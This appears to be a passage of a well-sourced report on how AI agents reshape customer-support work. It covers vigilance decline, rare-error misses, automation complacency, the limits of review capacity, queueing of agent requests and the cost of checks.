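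The evidence that these less skilled workers also slowed down is weaker than the evidence for the gap in creativity. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report the slowdown as a finding of the experiment. *From Mundane to Creative*, Luo, Jia and colleagues' own summary for managers, bases this claim on interviews with these workers and adds that all groups performed better in their sales calls with the bot. *AI Assistance, Employee Creativity, and Job Performance*, an earlier version of the study by Jia, Luo and colleagues, found that the bot raised efficiency only among the weakest employees, when they served easy customers. The accounts are compatible if less skilled workers became quicker with easy customers but served far fewer of them.

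The result also depends on what the AI does. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues contrast the telemarketing bot with software that suggested replies to support representatives during customer conversations. That software raised productivity by 15% on average and helped the least experienced representatives most. An AI agent that takes the easy cases and passes on the rest works like the bot. A company may also have to give its weaker representatives suggested replies if it wants them to handle the remaining cases.

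### Did easy calls give people a rest?

Many people in the industry believe that easy calls let representatives recover between difficult ones, and that AI agents have taken this rest away. ICMI makes this claim about three-minute calls such as status checks. Pasto (2026), an analyst at the research firm Forrester, writes in *When AI Gets Smarter, Agents Get Burnout* that AI has pushed representatives into a permanent "escalation" role. Two consultants told Customer Experience Dive much the same. Tim McDougal of Deloitte described clients whose staff get one unusual case after another, and Jeannie Walters of Experience Investigators said that easy calls no longer exist.

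These are opinions from people who advise managers, none of whom offers a measurement of recovery. Customer Experience Dive reports a Gartner finding that 60% of employees don't want to take on more complex tasks, but that preference could have as much to do with pay or training as with rest.

Cutting staff leaves each remaining representative with more hard calls, which follows from arithmetic and needs no survey. In the call centre with 100 representatives, each used to take 600 short calls and 400 long ones a month. If AI agents take the short calls and the company cuts the team to 70, the number needed for the remaining work, each person takes about 571 long calls. That is 43% more hard calls in the same number of hours on the phone, whether or not the short calls were ever restful. If the company kept all 100 people, each would still take 400 long calls and would have thirty hours a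 month free of calls. Managers who cut staff are therefore responsible for much of the strain they might blame on AI.

The other part, that a short call restores people, is much less certain. The telemarketing study offers some evidence against it. In a Temple University news article (2025), Luo estimated that 90% of people who get a cold call say they aren't interested, and reported that employees felt they saved mental energy once the bot handled those rejections. But a stranger hanging up is very different from a friendly customer asking when a parcel will arrive, and losing those friendly calls could still be a strain.

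Taobao's results are also weak evidence against the claim. Workers who gave up some of their standard chats did slightly better on the remaining ones, which suggests that the easy chats had been taking attention away from the others. But these workers lost only a small share of their easy work, and they handled several customers at once. Phone workers take one call at a time, so an easy call might give them a pause that an easy chat doesn't.

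A call centre could test this with records it already has. If each caller goes to whichever representative is free, the order of easy and hard calls is largely random. The company could therefore compare how well representatives handle a hard call after an easy one, after another hard one and after a few minutes without a call. If they did as well after a few minutes' break as after an easy call, the company could leave the routine calls to the AI agent and give people breaks instead. McDougal says some companies are considering the alternative of sending representatives an easier call after a difficult one, but doubts that it will work on a large scale.

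## Can people stay alert to output that is usually right?

A representative who takes over an escalated case knows that something has gone wrong, but a colleague who checks an AI agent's finished work mostly reads cases without errors. People are not good at spotting occasional errors in work that is usually right. Since the 1940s, psychologists have identified three separate reasons: people detect fewer errors the longer they watch, they miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and they check a machine less once it has proved reliable. Most of the evidence comes from people watching dials, searching pictures or checking computer code, so it is a better guide to why reviewers miss errors than to how many they would miss.

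### How many flags are right?

Researchers describe a checker's performance with two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty items the checker flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good items the checker flags.

Suppose a reviewer reads 500 of an agent's outputs a day and 1% of them are faulty. The reviewer catches 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Outputs | Flagged | Passed |
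|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Good | 495 | about 25 | about 470 |
| All | 500 | about 28 | about 472 |

Only about 3 of the 28 flags mark real errors, and two errors a day reach customers. Most flags are wrong because there are 99 good outputs for every faulty one, so even a small false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because this reviewer makes the right decision on about 95% of outputs, while someone who approved everything unread would be right 99% of the time. A company also can't learn the hit rate without re-examining the work or planting known errors in it.

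Now suppose the company installs a better agent, and only 0.1% of outputs are faulty. Over ten days the reviewer reads 5,000 outputs, of which five are faulty, and again catches three and misses two. But the reviewer also flags about 250 good outputs, so only one flag in 84 marks a real error. The reviewer catches a real error about once every three days.

Over ten days, two errors now reach customers instead of twenty. Even if the reviewer stopped reading, only five would get through. But the reviewer now has to read 1,667 outputs to catch one error, up from 167.

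The reviewer's two rates probably change when errors become rarer, although the calculation assumes that they stay the same. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, helps to explain why. The theory treats the evidence of an error as a score. Faulty outputs score higher on average than good ones, but the scores overlap, as when a shadow in a photo looks like a crack. The reviewer flags everything above some threshold, called the decision criterion, which represents how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging an output. Sensitivity represents how well the reviewer can tell good outputs from faulty ones, and is measured as the distance between the two average scores in standard deviations.

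The reviewer in the example has a sensitivity of about 1.9. If a team leader complains about needless flags, the reviewer may become stricter and flag only 1% of good outputs. If sensitivity stays the same, the reviewer then catches about 33% of faulty outputs. On a day with five faulty outputs, the reviewer raises fewer than seven flags, and one in four is right, compared with one in nine before. The reviewer's work looks better, but more than three errors get through instead of two.

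### Decline over time on watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators were missing German submarines. In Mackworth's best-known test, people watched a pointer move in steps around a clock-like device for more than two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the session went on.

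*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Mackworth found a robust decline in vigilance after the first half hour, for sounds as well as sights. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a manager's reminder to stay alert is unlikely to do much. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that in later studies the decline typically set in within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it occurring in the first 15.

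Psychologists have argued for more than sixty years about what declines as people keep watch. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers adopt a stricter criterion, so they still see the signals but become reluctant to report doubtful ones. In the same year Mackworth and Taylor concluded that watchers lose sensitivity. Parasuraman later proposed that both could be right. In his analysis, the stricter criterion appeared regardless of the task, but sensitivity fell only when events came about every two and a half seconds or faster and the watcher had to compare each with a remembered standard. In 1995 See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority.

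Thomson and colleagues objected that many of these losses could be illusions. People make almost no false alarms in an easy task, so if they become stricter about responding, only their hits can fall much, which looks like lost sensitivity. To test this, they asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals and mixed in words for other animals, which attracted more false alarms. When they compared responses to the two kinds of word, the criterion still shifted but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses are artefacts but think it unwarranted to dismiss them all.

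They also take seriously the simpler possibility that people stop looking for a while. Someone who is daydreaming makes neither hits nor false alarms, and this is statistically hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

A company that wants fewer missed errors would have to respond differently depending on why reviewers miss them. It could persuade a reviewer who is reluctant to flag output to flag more doubtful cases, though this would also produce more false alarms. That would not help a reviewer who has stopped reading, who may need a break or a change of task.

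Part of the decline may be learning. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies which suggests that watchers expect too many signals at first and gradually report fewer to match the true number. A reviewer working with a good agent would likewise learn in the first hour to expect fewer errors.

### Rare errors

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. Participants searched for a target in crowded pictures somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

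*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people adopted a much stricter criterion, and their sensitivity did not clearly change. The direction of the shift in criterion is solid, but its size is uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that journals favored striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

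Feedback after every picture made the shift larger, although feedback had helped Mackworth's watchers. This is probably because nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find when targets are rare. Reviewers in offices seldom learn immediately whether each decision was right, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the problem for many real searches.

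How often each kind of error appears matters, as well as the overall error rate. In a game that Mitroff and Biggs studied, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may explain some of the gap. A refund agent that makes mistakes in 1% of cases may make a particular mistake, such as refunding the wrong one of two identical orders, only once in several thousand cases.

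In some experiments, people had seen the target but answered too fast. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects. Misses rose from 10% when half of the pictures contained a tool to 19% when 10% did and 31% when 2% did. Half of the participants, however, could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Their final miss rates were 4%, 10% and 10%, which removed most of the difference between common and rare targets. They had fallen into a rhythm of answering "absent" and noticed their mistake a moment later. On a support desk, a short delay before an approved refund is sent might let staff reverse some errors of this kind.

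Hasty answers don't fully explain why people miss rare targets. Eye-tracking studies have found that people often never look directly at these targets, and that they are more likely to dismiss the ones they do look at. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as stubborn and lists evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect applied to radiologists, who work more slowly, spending 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and reading fewer than 100 a day. They cited a radiology study that had found no significant effect of rarity. A later study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did find one. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that experts missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. This is one study,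 and the researchers advise caution, but the result makes it hard to believe that expertise and a slower pace are enough protection.

### Reliable machines get less checking

A person searching for rare targets has to look at every picture, but someone supervising a machine can choose to look at something else. Researchers call it complacency when the supervisor monitors less than they should and misses failures as a result.

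*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiment. Forty people operated a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some people the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. People with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than people with the alternating one. An AI agent that performs steadily for months is closer to the constant routine.

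The reliability of automation also affects how well people monitor it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though they still did worse than people who worked by hand.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice doesn't eliminate it. The paper reports much the same about automation bias, which neither training nor instructions prevent. The Taobao workers who supervised AI chats had competing tasks of this kind, because they were also answering other customers themselves.

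Researchers disagree about whether complacency deserves its name. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes some theorists' view that it is sensible to monitor a reliable machine less, because attention takes effort. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people with highly reliable aids also make better decisions overall than people with poor ones. Below a reliability of roughly 70% to 75%, an aid may be worse than none.

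The theorists have a point when errors do little harm. With the better agent in the example, the reviewer spends more than three working days finding one error. That is a poor use of time if the error is a mistaken $60 refund, but it may be worthwhile if the error is a wrongly rejected claim for surgery. Whether a reviewer is complacent depends on how much checking the work deserves, and the employer has to set that standard. A reviewer told to read everything but given time to read only a third of it will look complacent whatever they do.

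### "Looks Fine to Me": an experiment with programmers

The experiment that comes closest to reviewing an AI agent's work involved programming, not a frontline job. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people, most of them intermediate programmers, six short Python tasks. In each task, an AI coding agent wrote one function. Before handing over the code, participants could read, edit or test it, or question the agent.

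The researchers controlled what the agent produced. The code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it contained a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not catch. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment identified the problem. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants worked in two rounds, each with one task of every kind. After the first round, they saw how their solutions had performed.

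Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they found and fixed silent defects in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to do so (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Their confidence in these 43 tasks was almost as high as in the tasks where they succeeded.

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory ones, but many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. One task, for example, was to total members' charges minus their refunds, and the agent's code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. In about half of all the tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the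 defect, and in five of those they didn't realise what the evidence meant.

The results varied greatly with the defect. Nine of 12 people dealt with the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes. A company therefore learns little from an average hit rate unless it also knows what kinds of error its agent makes.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than others. If the same is true of support work, a company should choose reviewers who know its products and policies over those who are merely comfortable with AI.

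Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for outward signs of good checking, but found no reliable ones in eye movements or heart measurements. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 on the others, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent 62% of their time not typing in the successful tasks, compared with 43% in the others, presumably because they were reading and thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by keyboard activity could easily mark down the careful ones.

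In the most quoted result, participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. This fits the idea that a failure makes people more alert and a single success makes them less alert again. But the second figure comes from six people, and three more resolved defects would have raised it to 36%. Across all tasks, participants caught about four in ten silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

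The improvement in the second round is also hard to interpret. Participants may have learned the task, or they may have concluded from their results that the researchers were setting traps. In an interview, one participant said they had concluded this. Four of the six tasks began with faulty code, so extra suspicion was justified. On a support desk with a good agent, reviewers who received honest feedback would mostly learn that the output was fine.

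Errors were so common that the experiment can't measure the effect of errors being rare. It does show a further difficulty: people can be awake, active and suspicious and still not know what to test.

### Does boredom cause the misses?

Boredom is the unpleasant state of wanting to do something satisfying and being unable to. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure both trait boredom, a person's general tendency to get bored, and state boredom, how bored someone feels at a given moment. *High state boredom vastly affects psychiatric inpatients and predicts their treatment duration* used the two usual questionnaires, the Boredom Proneness Scale for trait boredom and the Multidimensional State Boredom Scale for state boredom.

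*Exploring the relationship between boredom and sustained attention* found that people who get bored easily do worse on tests of sustained attention, but this doesn't establish that boredom makes them miss things. Hunter and Eastwood (2018), in *Boredom and Attention*, suggest that people may feel bored in the moment because they are struggling to pay attention. A later paper on children, *Boredom proneness and inattention in children with and without ADHD*, interprets the same results differently. People's boredom both before and after a block of the test was correlated with their errors, so boredom could be both a cause and a consequence of inattention. These correlations can't establish which explanation is right.

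If boredom causes lapses, a company that makes reviewing more interesting will also catch more errors. But if boredom is only a by-product of strained attention, the same change would make the job more pleasant and might not reduce the error rate.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, come closest to connecting boredom with rare errors. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in half the displays for some people and in a tenth for others. After about one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, mind wandering explained the misses so well that the rarity of the target added little to the explanation.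 This surprised Dewis and colleagues, who concluded more cautiously that rarity probably has some direct effect too.

The reports of mind wandering call for further caution because the difference between the groups was clear only on displays that contained a T. People could not know in advance which displays would contain one, so if long empty stretches made minds wander, the group with rare targets should have reported more wandering on both kinds of display. Perhaps some people realised that they had just missed a T, as many of Fleck and Mitroff's participants did, and blamed it on a wandering mind. Finding a T may also have drawn people's attention back to the task. Either would make mind wandering seem to matter more than it does. In addition, the researchers measured mind wandering but not boredom, which they took to be its likely source.

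There is less evidence from monitoring work. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* describes an experiment in which 16 volunteers from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA supervised an automated system. The researchers expected minds to wander more when the system was more reliable, but found no such link. Mind wandering did affect how engaged people were. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the result holds, complacency and mind wandering are separate problems, and a reviewer who trusts the agent too much may be thinking hard about some other part of the job.

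Computer security analysts do office work that resembles case review. They read large numbers of automated alerts, most of them false, to find the few real attacks. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes this as tedious, monotonous work that demands sustained attention. That matches the complaints about approving AI output, but this description doesn't show how many attacks analysts miss because of boredom.

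### From the laboratory to the support desk

Mackworth's clock is a poor model of reading case files. Its double step lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it, whereas a refund case stays on the screen until the reviewer closes it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance tasks and medical scans. This difference matters because Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch when the signal stays in view. Case review is also slower. A reviewer who gets through 500 outputs in eight hours has nearly a minute for each, while the clearest losses of sensitivity occurred with events less than three seconds apart.

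The decline over time should therefore be a bigger danger for someone who watches live chats, where the moment to step in can pass, than for someone who checks finished cases. A checker can still get tired or stop concentrating. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* raises the question of how far findings from dull, uneventful laboratory tasks apply to a busy office, and nobody has answered it for support work.

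The research on rare targets fits the checking of finished output better, since the material stays in view and the mammography study involved professionals doing their own job. But someone searching for a tool or a T knows what it looks like, and someone checking an agent's output may not know what the error looks like. In the Taobao refund chat, rereading the agent's reply would not have revealed the missing service fee. For errors like that, the programmers' failure to choose a test that would expose the mistake is probably the better guide.

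Complacency research applies to people whose main job is something other than supervising agents, such as a finance manager who approves refunds between meetings or a representative handling three chats of their own. Someone who approves actions all day may also suffer from approval fatigue, and has many chances to fall into the rhythm of automatic answers that Fleck and Mitroff describe.

These experiments also lasted hours at most, while a reviewer may work with the same agent for months. Reviewers who have seen it quote the wrong returns policy several times will know to look for that, an advantage no participant in *Looks Fine to Me* had. This experience may not help when the company updates the agent and a new mistake replaces the old one.

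## How much agent output can one person review?

One person can carefully check a few hundred short outputs a day, and AI agents can produce several times that many. So even an alert reviewer who knows what to look for must skip some of the output or hurry through all of it. Someone who oversees agents while they work faces a similar limit, which depends on how often the agents need help and how long each request takes to handle.

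### 240 reviews a day

Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day after breaks and meetings, and a careful review takes 90 seconds. That allows 240 reviews a day. If the agents produce 1,200 outputs a day, the reviewer can check a fifth of them carefully or spend 18 seconds on each. Carefully checking all of them would take five reviewers.

Whether it is better to review everything quickly or a random fifth carefully depends on how much the reviewer misses when hurrying. If a careful review catches 60% of errors, carefully reviewing a random fifth catches 12% of all errors, so quick reviews of everything do better if they catch more than 12%. They probably catch that many if the typical error is obvious, such as a $600 refund for a $60 lamp, but probably not if the reviewer has to open the order and compare it with the returns policy, since that alone may take more than 18 seconds. A company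 can also beat 12% by choosing which cases to review carefully instead of drawing them at random.

Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how errors enter long tasks, cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A person who can do 240 reviews a day could therefore cover about 610 outputs from the first system or 810 from the second. The second system may have given better signs of which answers were doubtful. The same paper cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the output, so review capacity matters to many companies.

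### Agents outpace their readers at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies the workforce of the company that develops the Claude models. It estimates how long it would take an employee to read everything their agents write in a week. Hochstein gives the results by department.

| Department | Reading time per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
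|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer could not read all of the output even without sleeping. The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, the unit of text that a language model produces.

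These hours are a poor measure of how much review the work needs. Checking takes longer than reading, because someone who reads that an invoice total is correct still has to open the invoice. But much of what agents write along the way may not need a reader. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, code that agents wrote was as likely to be deleted or reversed later as code that the same people wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. That is some evidence that engineers can skip a lot of reading without obvious damage, although people only reverse a change after they notice a problem.

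Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in employees' Claude sessions waiting for a person. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether this idle time matters to the business. Idle time would matter more on a support desk, where a customer is often waiting too.

Employees also struggle to tell which of the agents' requests are urgent. One engineer compared the agents to children who sound as desperate when they want a juice box opened as when they have a bleeding finger.

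Anthropic's employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as building dashboards to monitor agents and getting one agent to review another. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of their Claude sessions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* article, describes the 22% as a share of employees' time. But the researchers had software classify a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so the figure describes what people use Claude for, not how they spend their time. The 29% for the infrastructure group, which Hochstein presents as a share of time, probably has the same basis.

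Anthropic sells the agents it studied and has not released the raw data. Outside researchers quoted by the *Guardian* questioned the motives behind the report and its framing. Anthropic's staff also differ from most frontline workers. They can largely decide how much work to give their agents and can leave a finished draft until the next day, while customers determine how many cases reach a claims handler. The study is good evidence that agents can produce more than people can read, but it doesn't show how many reviewers an insurer should hire.

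### How many agents can one person run?

In robotics research, "fan-out" is the number of machines that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away, and the time that each intervention takes.

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ intervention time + 1

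Their example is a simple robot that travels in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops for new instructions. If a robot runs for nine minutes and each intervention takes three, the person can help three other robots before the first needs attention again. Adding the first robot gives a fan-out of four.

If the person needs an extra minute at each switch to remember what the robot was doing, each intervention takes four minutes and fan-out falls to 9 ÷ 4 + 1, or 3.25. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divide an intervention into finding the robot that needs help, getting back into its situation, solving the problem and entering the command. They expect the first two parts to take longer as the number of robots grows. If each robot in the group added another fifteen seconds to every intervention, fan-out would drop to about 2.9. On a support desk, getting back into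 the situation means reading the conversation, so a poor summary reduces the number of agents a representative can handle.

Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured it by letting simulated robots run alone until they stopped making progress. In actual use, people stepped in sooner, because they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get round an obstacle. A company would also overestimate neglect time if it counted only the minutes between an agent's requests for help while its representatives checked on the agent more often.

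Some unattended time is useless because it comes in small pieces. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes people who sit idle while an agent works because the wait is brief and unpredictable. A representative could settle another case in a single nine-minute gap, but not if the same nine minutes were split into eighteen gaps of thirty seconds.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich note that an operator can leave a robot alone for longer if it moves more slowly. Similarly, if AI support agents took twice as long over each customer, one representative could oversee more of them without settling any more cases.

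The formula fits AI agents less well when errors are hard to see. A robot stops when it hits a tree, but an agent that refunds the wrong order keeps working, so its neglect time appears long despite the error. In their model of robot teams, Crandall and Cummings (2007) also assume that the robots are identical and their tasks are independent. But a representative may have to switch between refunds, billing disputes and closed accounts, and a single mistake in the returns policy can make every agent need help in the same hour.

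### Why the queue grows so quickly

A fan-out of four can keep the worker constantly busy without making any agent wait only if the agents need help in perfect rotation. In practice, some requests arrive together, and at other times the worker has nothing to do. If agents work alone for an average of nine minutes and then need an average of three minutes of help, with both times varying randomly as the simplest queueing models assume, a worker with four agents is busy 79% of the time and requests wait about three minutes on average. With eight agents, the worker is busy 99% of the time and the average wait is twelve minutes. Doubling the number of agents therefore lets the worker handle only a quarter more requests.

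At least an agent that is waiting for help makes no new requests. Customers keep arriving however long the queue is, so their waits can grow much longer. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average wait before a worker picks up a case is

handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

A worker who needs three minutes per case can settle at most twenty an hour. The waits look like this:

| Cases an hour | Busy share | Average wait |
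|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |

The nineteenth case more than doubles the wait because the reviewer has so little spare time to catch up. A reviewer who is busy 90% of the time has six free minutes an hour, so a burst of cases that leaves them eighteen minutes behind takes about three hours to clear. They can't use quiet minutes before the burst to get ahead, because the cases haven't arrived yet. If every case took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long but would rise just as steeply.

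If ten workers were each busy 90% of the time, customers would wait about two minutes with a shared queue, compared with 27 if each worker had a separate one. However, whoever is free may know nothing about the case and need the extra minute to read it. Taobao's designated workers could avoid that delay, but they might be busy when a chat went wrong.

A company can also change when its agents ask for help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that share one person's attention and can either search for missing information themselves or ask the person. A successful search spares the person an interruption, but an agent that asks early can work on other parts of its task while it waits. Agents with more work that doesn't depend on the answer may therefore do better to ask sooner, which puts more demand on the person. In a refund chat, the agent often has nothing else to do, and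 the customer notices the whole delay.

Agents that give work to one another could fill the queue even faster. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures including oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene."

### Remote assistants for driverless taxis

In driverless taxi services, a few people help many cars. When a car can't proceed, or its software has low confidence in how to, a remote assistant answers its query or sends it advice. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. The cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if the assistants were never idle, they could spend an average of at most about 1.8 minutes on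 each ride.

The figure of 43 vehicles per assistant is a ceiling, because the 3,000 vehicles aren't necessarily all on the road at once. Each assistant may cover far fewer at a given moment. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Without that number, an outsider can't tell whether an assistant is overworked or waiting for something to happen.

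The ratio of operators to vehicles also depends on regulation. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three self-driving vehicles, but have since loosened the rule.

A claims department shouldn't copy the figure of 43, because Waymo's assistants respond to cars that need help, which is closer to taking escalations than to checking finished work. They also don't drive the cars. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress it had never used remote driving for driving tasks. The car can reject advice, and several companies' cars will usually pull over if they lose contact with an assistant. An AI agent can also pause a claim, but only if something flags the claim as needing a person. An assistant can often answer from what the car's cameras show,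 while a disputed claim may require an hour with the file.

Even these short interventions can go wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A company's staffing ratio doesn't measure whether its assistants' answers are right.

### When does a check pay for itself?

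If nobody can check everything, a company needs to know which checks are worth the money. A review pays when the loss that it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

error rate × detection rate × loss per error > cost of review

Dividing both sides by the detection rate and the loss gives the lowest error rate at which checking pays:

error rate > cost of review ÷ (detection rate × loss per error)

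At $30 an hour, a 90-second review costs $0.75. If it catches 60% of errors and each error costs the company $200, a review is worth its cost only when the agent's error rate is above 0.75 ÷ (0.6 × 200), or 0.625%. At a 1% error rate, each review prevents an average of $1.20 in losses. At 0.1%, it prevents $0.12, and the company spends $1,250 on reviews for every $200 error it catches.

The threshold is sensitive to all three numbers. If an error costs $60 instead of $200, the threshold rises from 0.625% to 2.1%. Reviewers may also become less likely to notice errors as errors become rarer. If they catch only 40%, the threshold for a $200 error rises to 0.94%. If the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of good outputs and each false alarm takes $4 of staff time to sort out, the threshold rises from 0.625% to 0.79%.

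The formula also assumes that the company can buy more review time whenever a check is worthwhile. With only 240 reviews available for 1,200 outputs, a worthwhile check may still take the place of a more valuable one. *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (2025) proposes a rule for this problem in software development. The rule weighs the predicted benefit of each human intervention against the time it needs, within a fixed total time, and accounts for the agent's chance of success.

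The information from a review can be worth more than the correction, because the company can use it to prevent similar errors. A reviewer who discovers that an agent is using last year's returns policy can correct one customer's refund, and the company can then update the agent before it makes the same mistake with others. If each error found prevents nine more like it, the threshold falls from 0.625% to 0.0625%. Checks may also deter customer fraud, since a customer may hesitate to send a photo of somebody else's broken lamp if a person might look at it.

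The formula's more serious omission is harm to customers. When an agent wrongly refuses a $180 refund, the company keeps the $180, and the mistake may cost it nothing unless the customer complains or shops elsewhere. A company using the formula would therefore check payments but not refusals, unless it deliberately added the customer's loss to the calculation.

The company also can't know the error rate without checking. If it stops all reviews because the rate has fallen to 0.1%, it may not notice when an update to the agent raises the rate to 2%. Some reviews are therefore worth paying for to measure the error rate, even when they cost more than they save by catching errors.

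## Do supervisors lose the skills they need?

Beginners are probably at greater risk than experienced workers. In the main study of experts, doctors who had begun using AI found fewer growths when working without it than they had before, but a later trial found no lasting loss. Programmers who learned a new tool with an AI assistant knew less about the tool afterwards than those who learned without one. But support representatives who received advice from an AI seem to have learned from it. None of these people supervised AI agents on a support desk, so their results are only a rough guide to that job.

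### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Her examples came from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which usually leaves the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. While the system works, the operator gets no practice, and physical skill fades. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, but after a long time watching, the same person may overshoot and over-correct like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often, and they build this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine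 operation.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. If a system needs help once a year, its operator learns almost nothing from the job itself. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, which later revisited the argument, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

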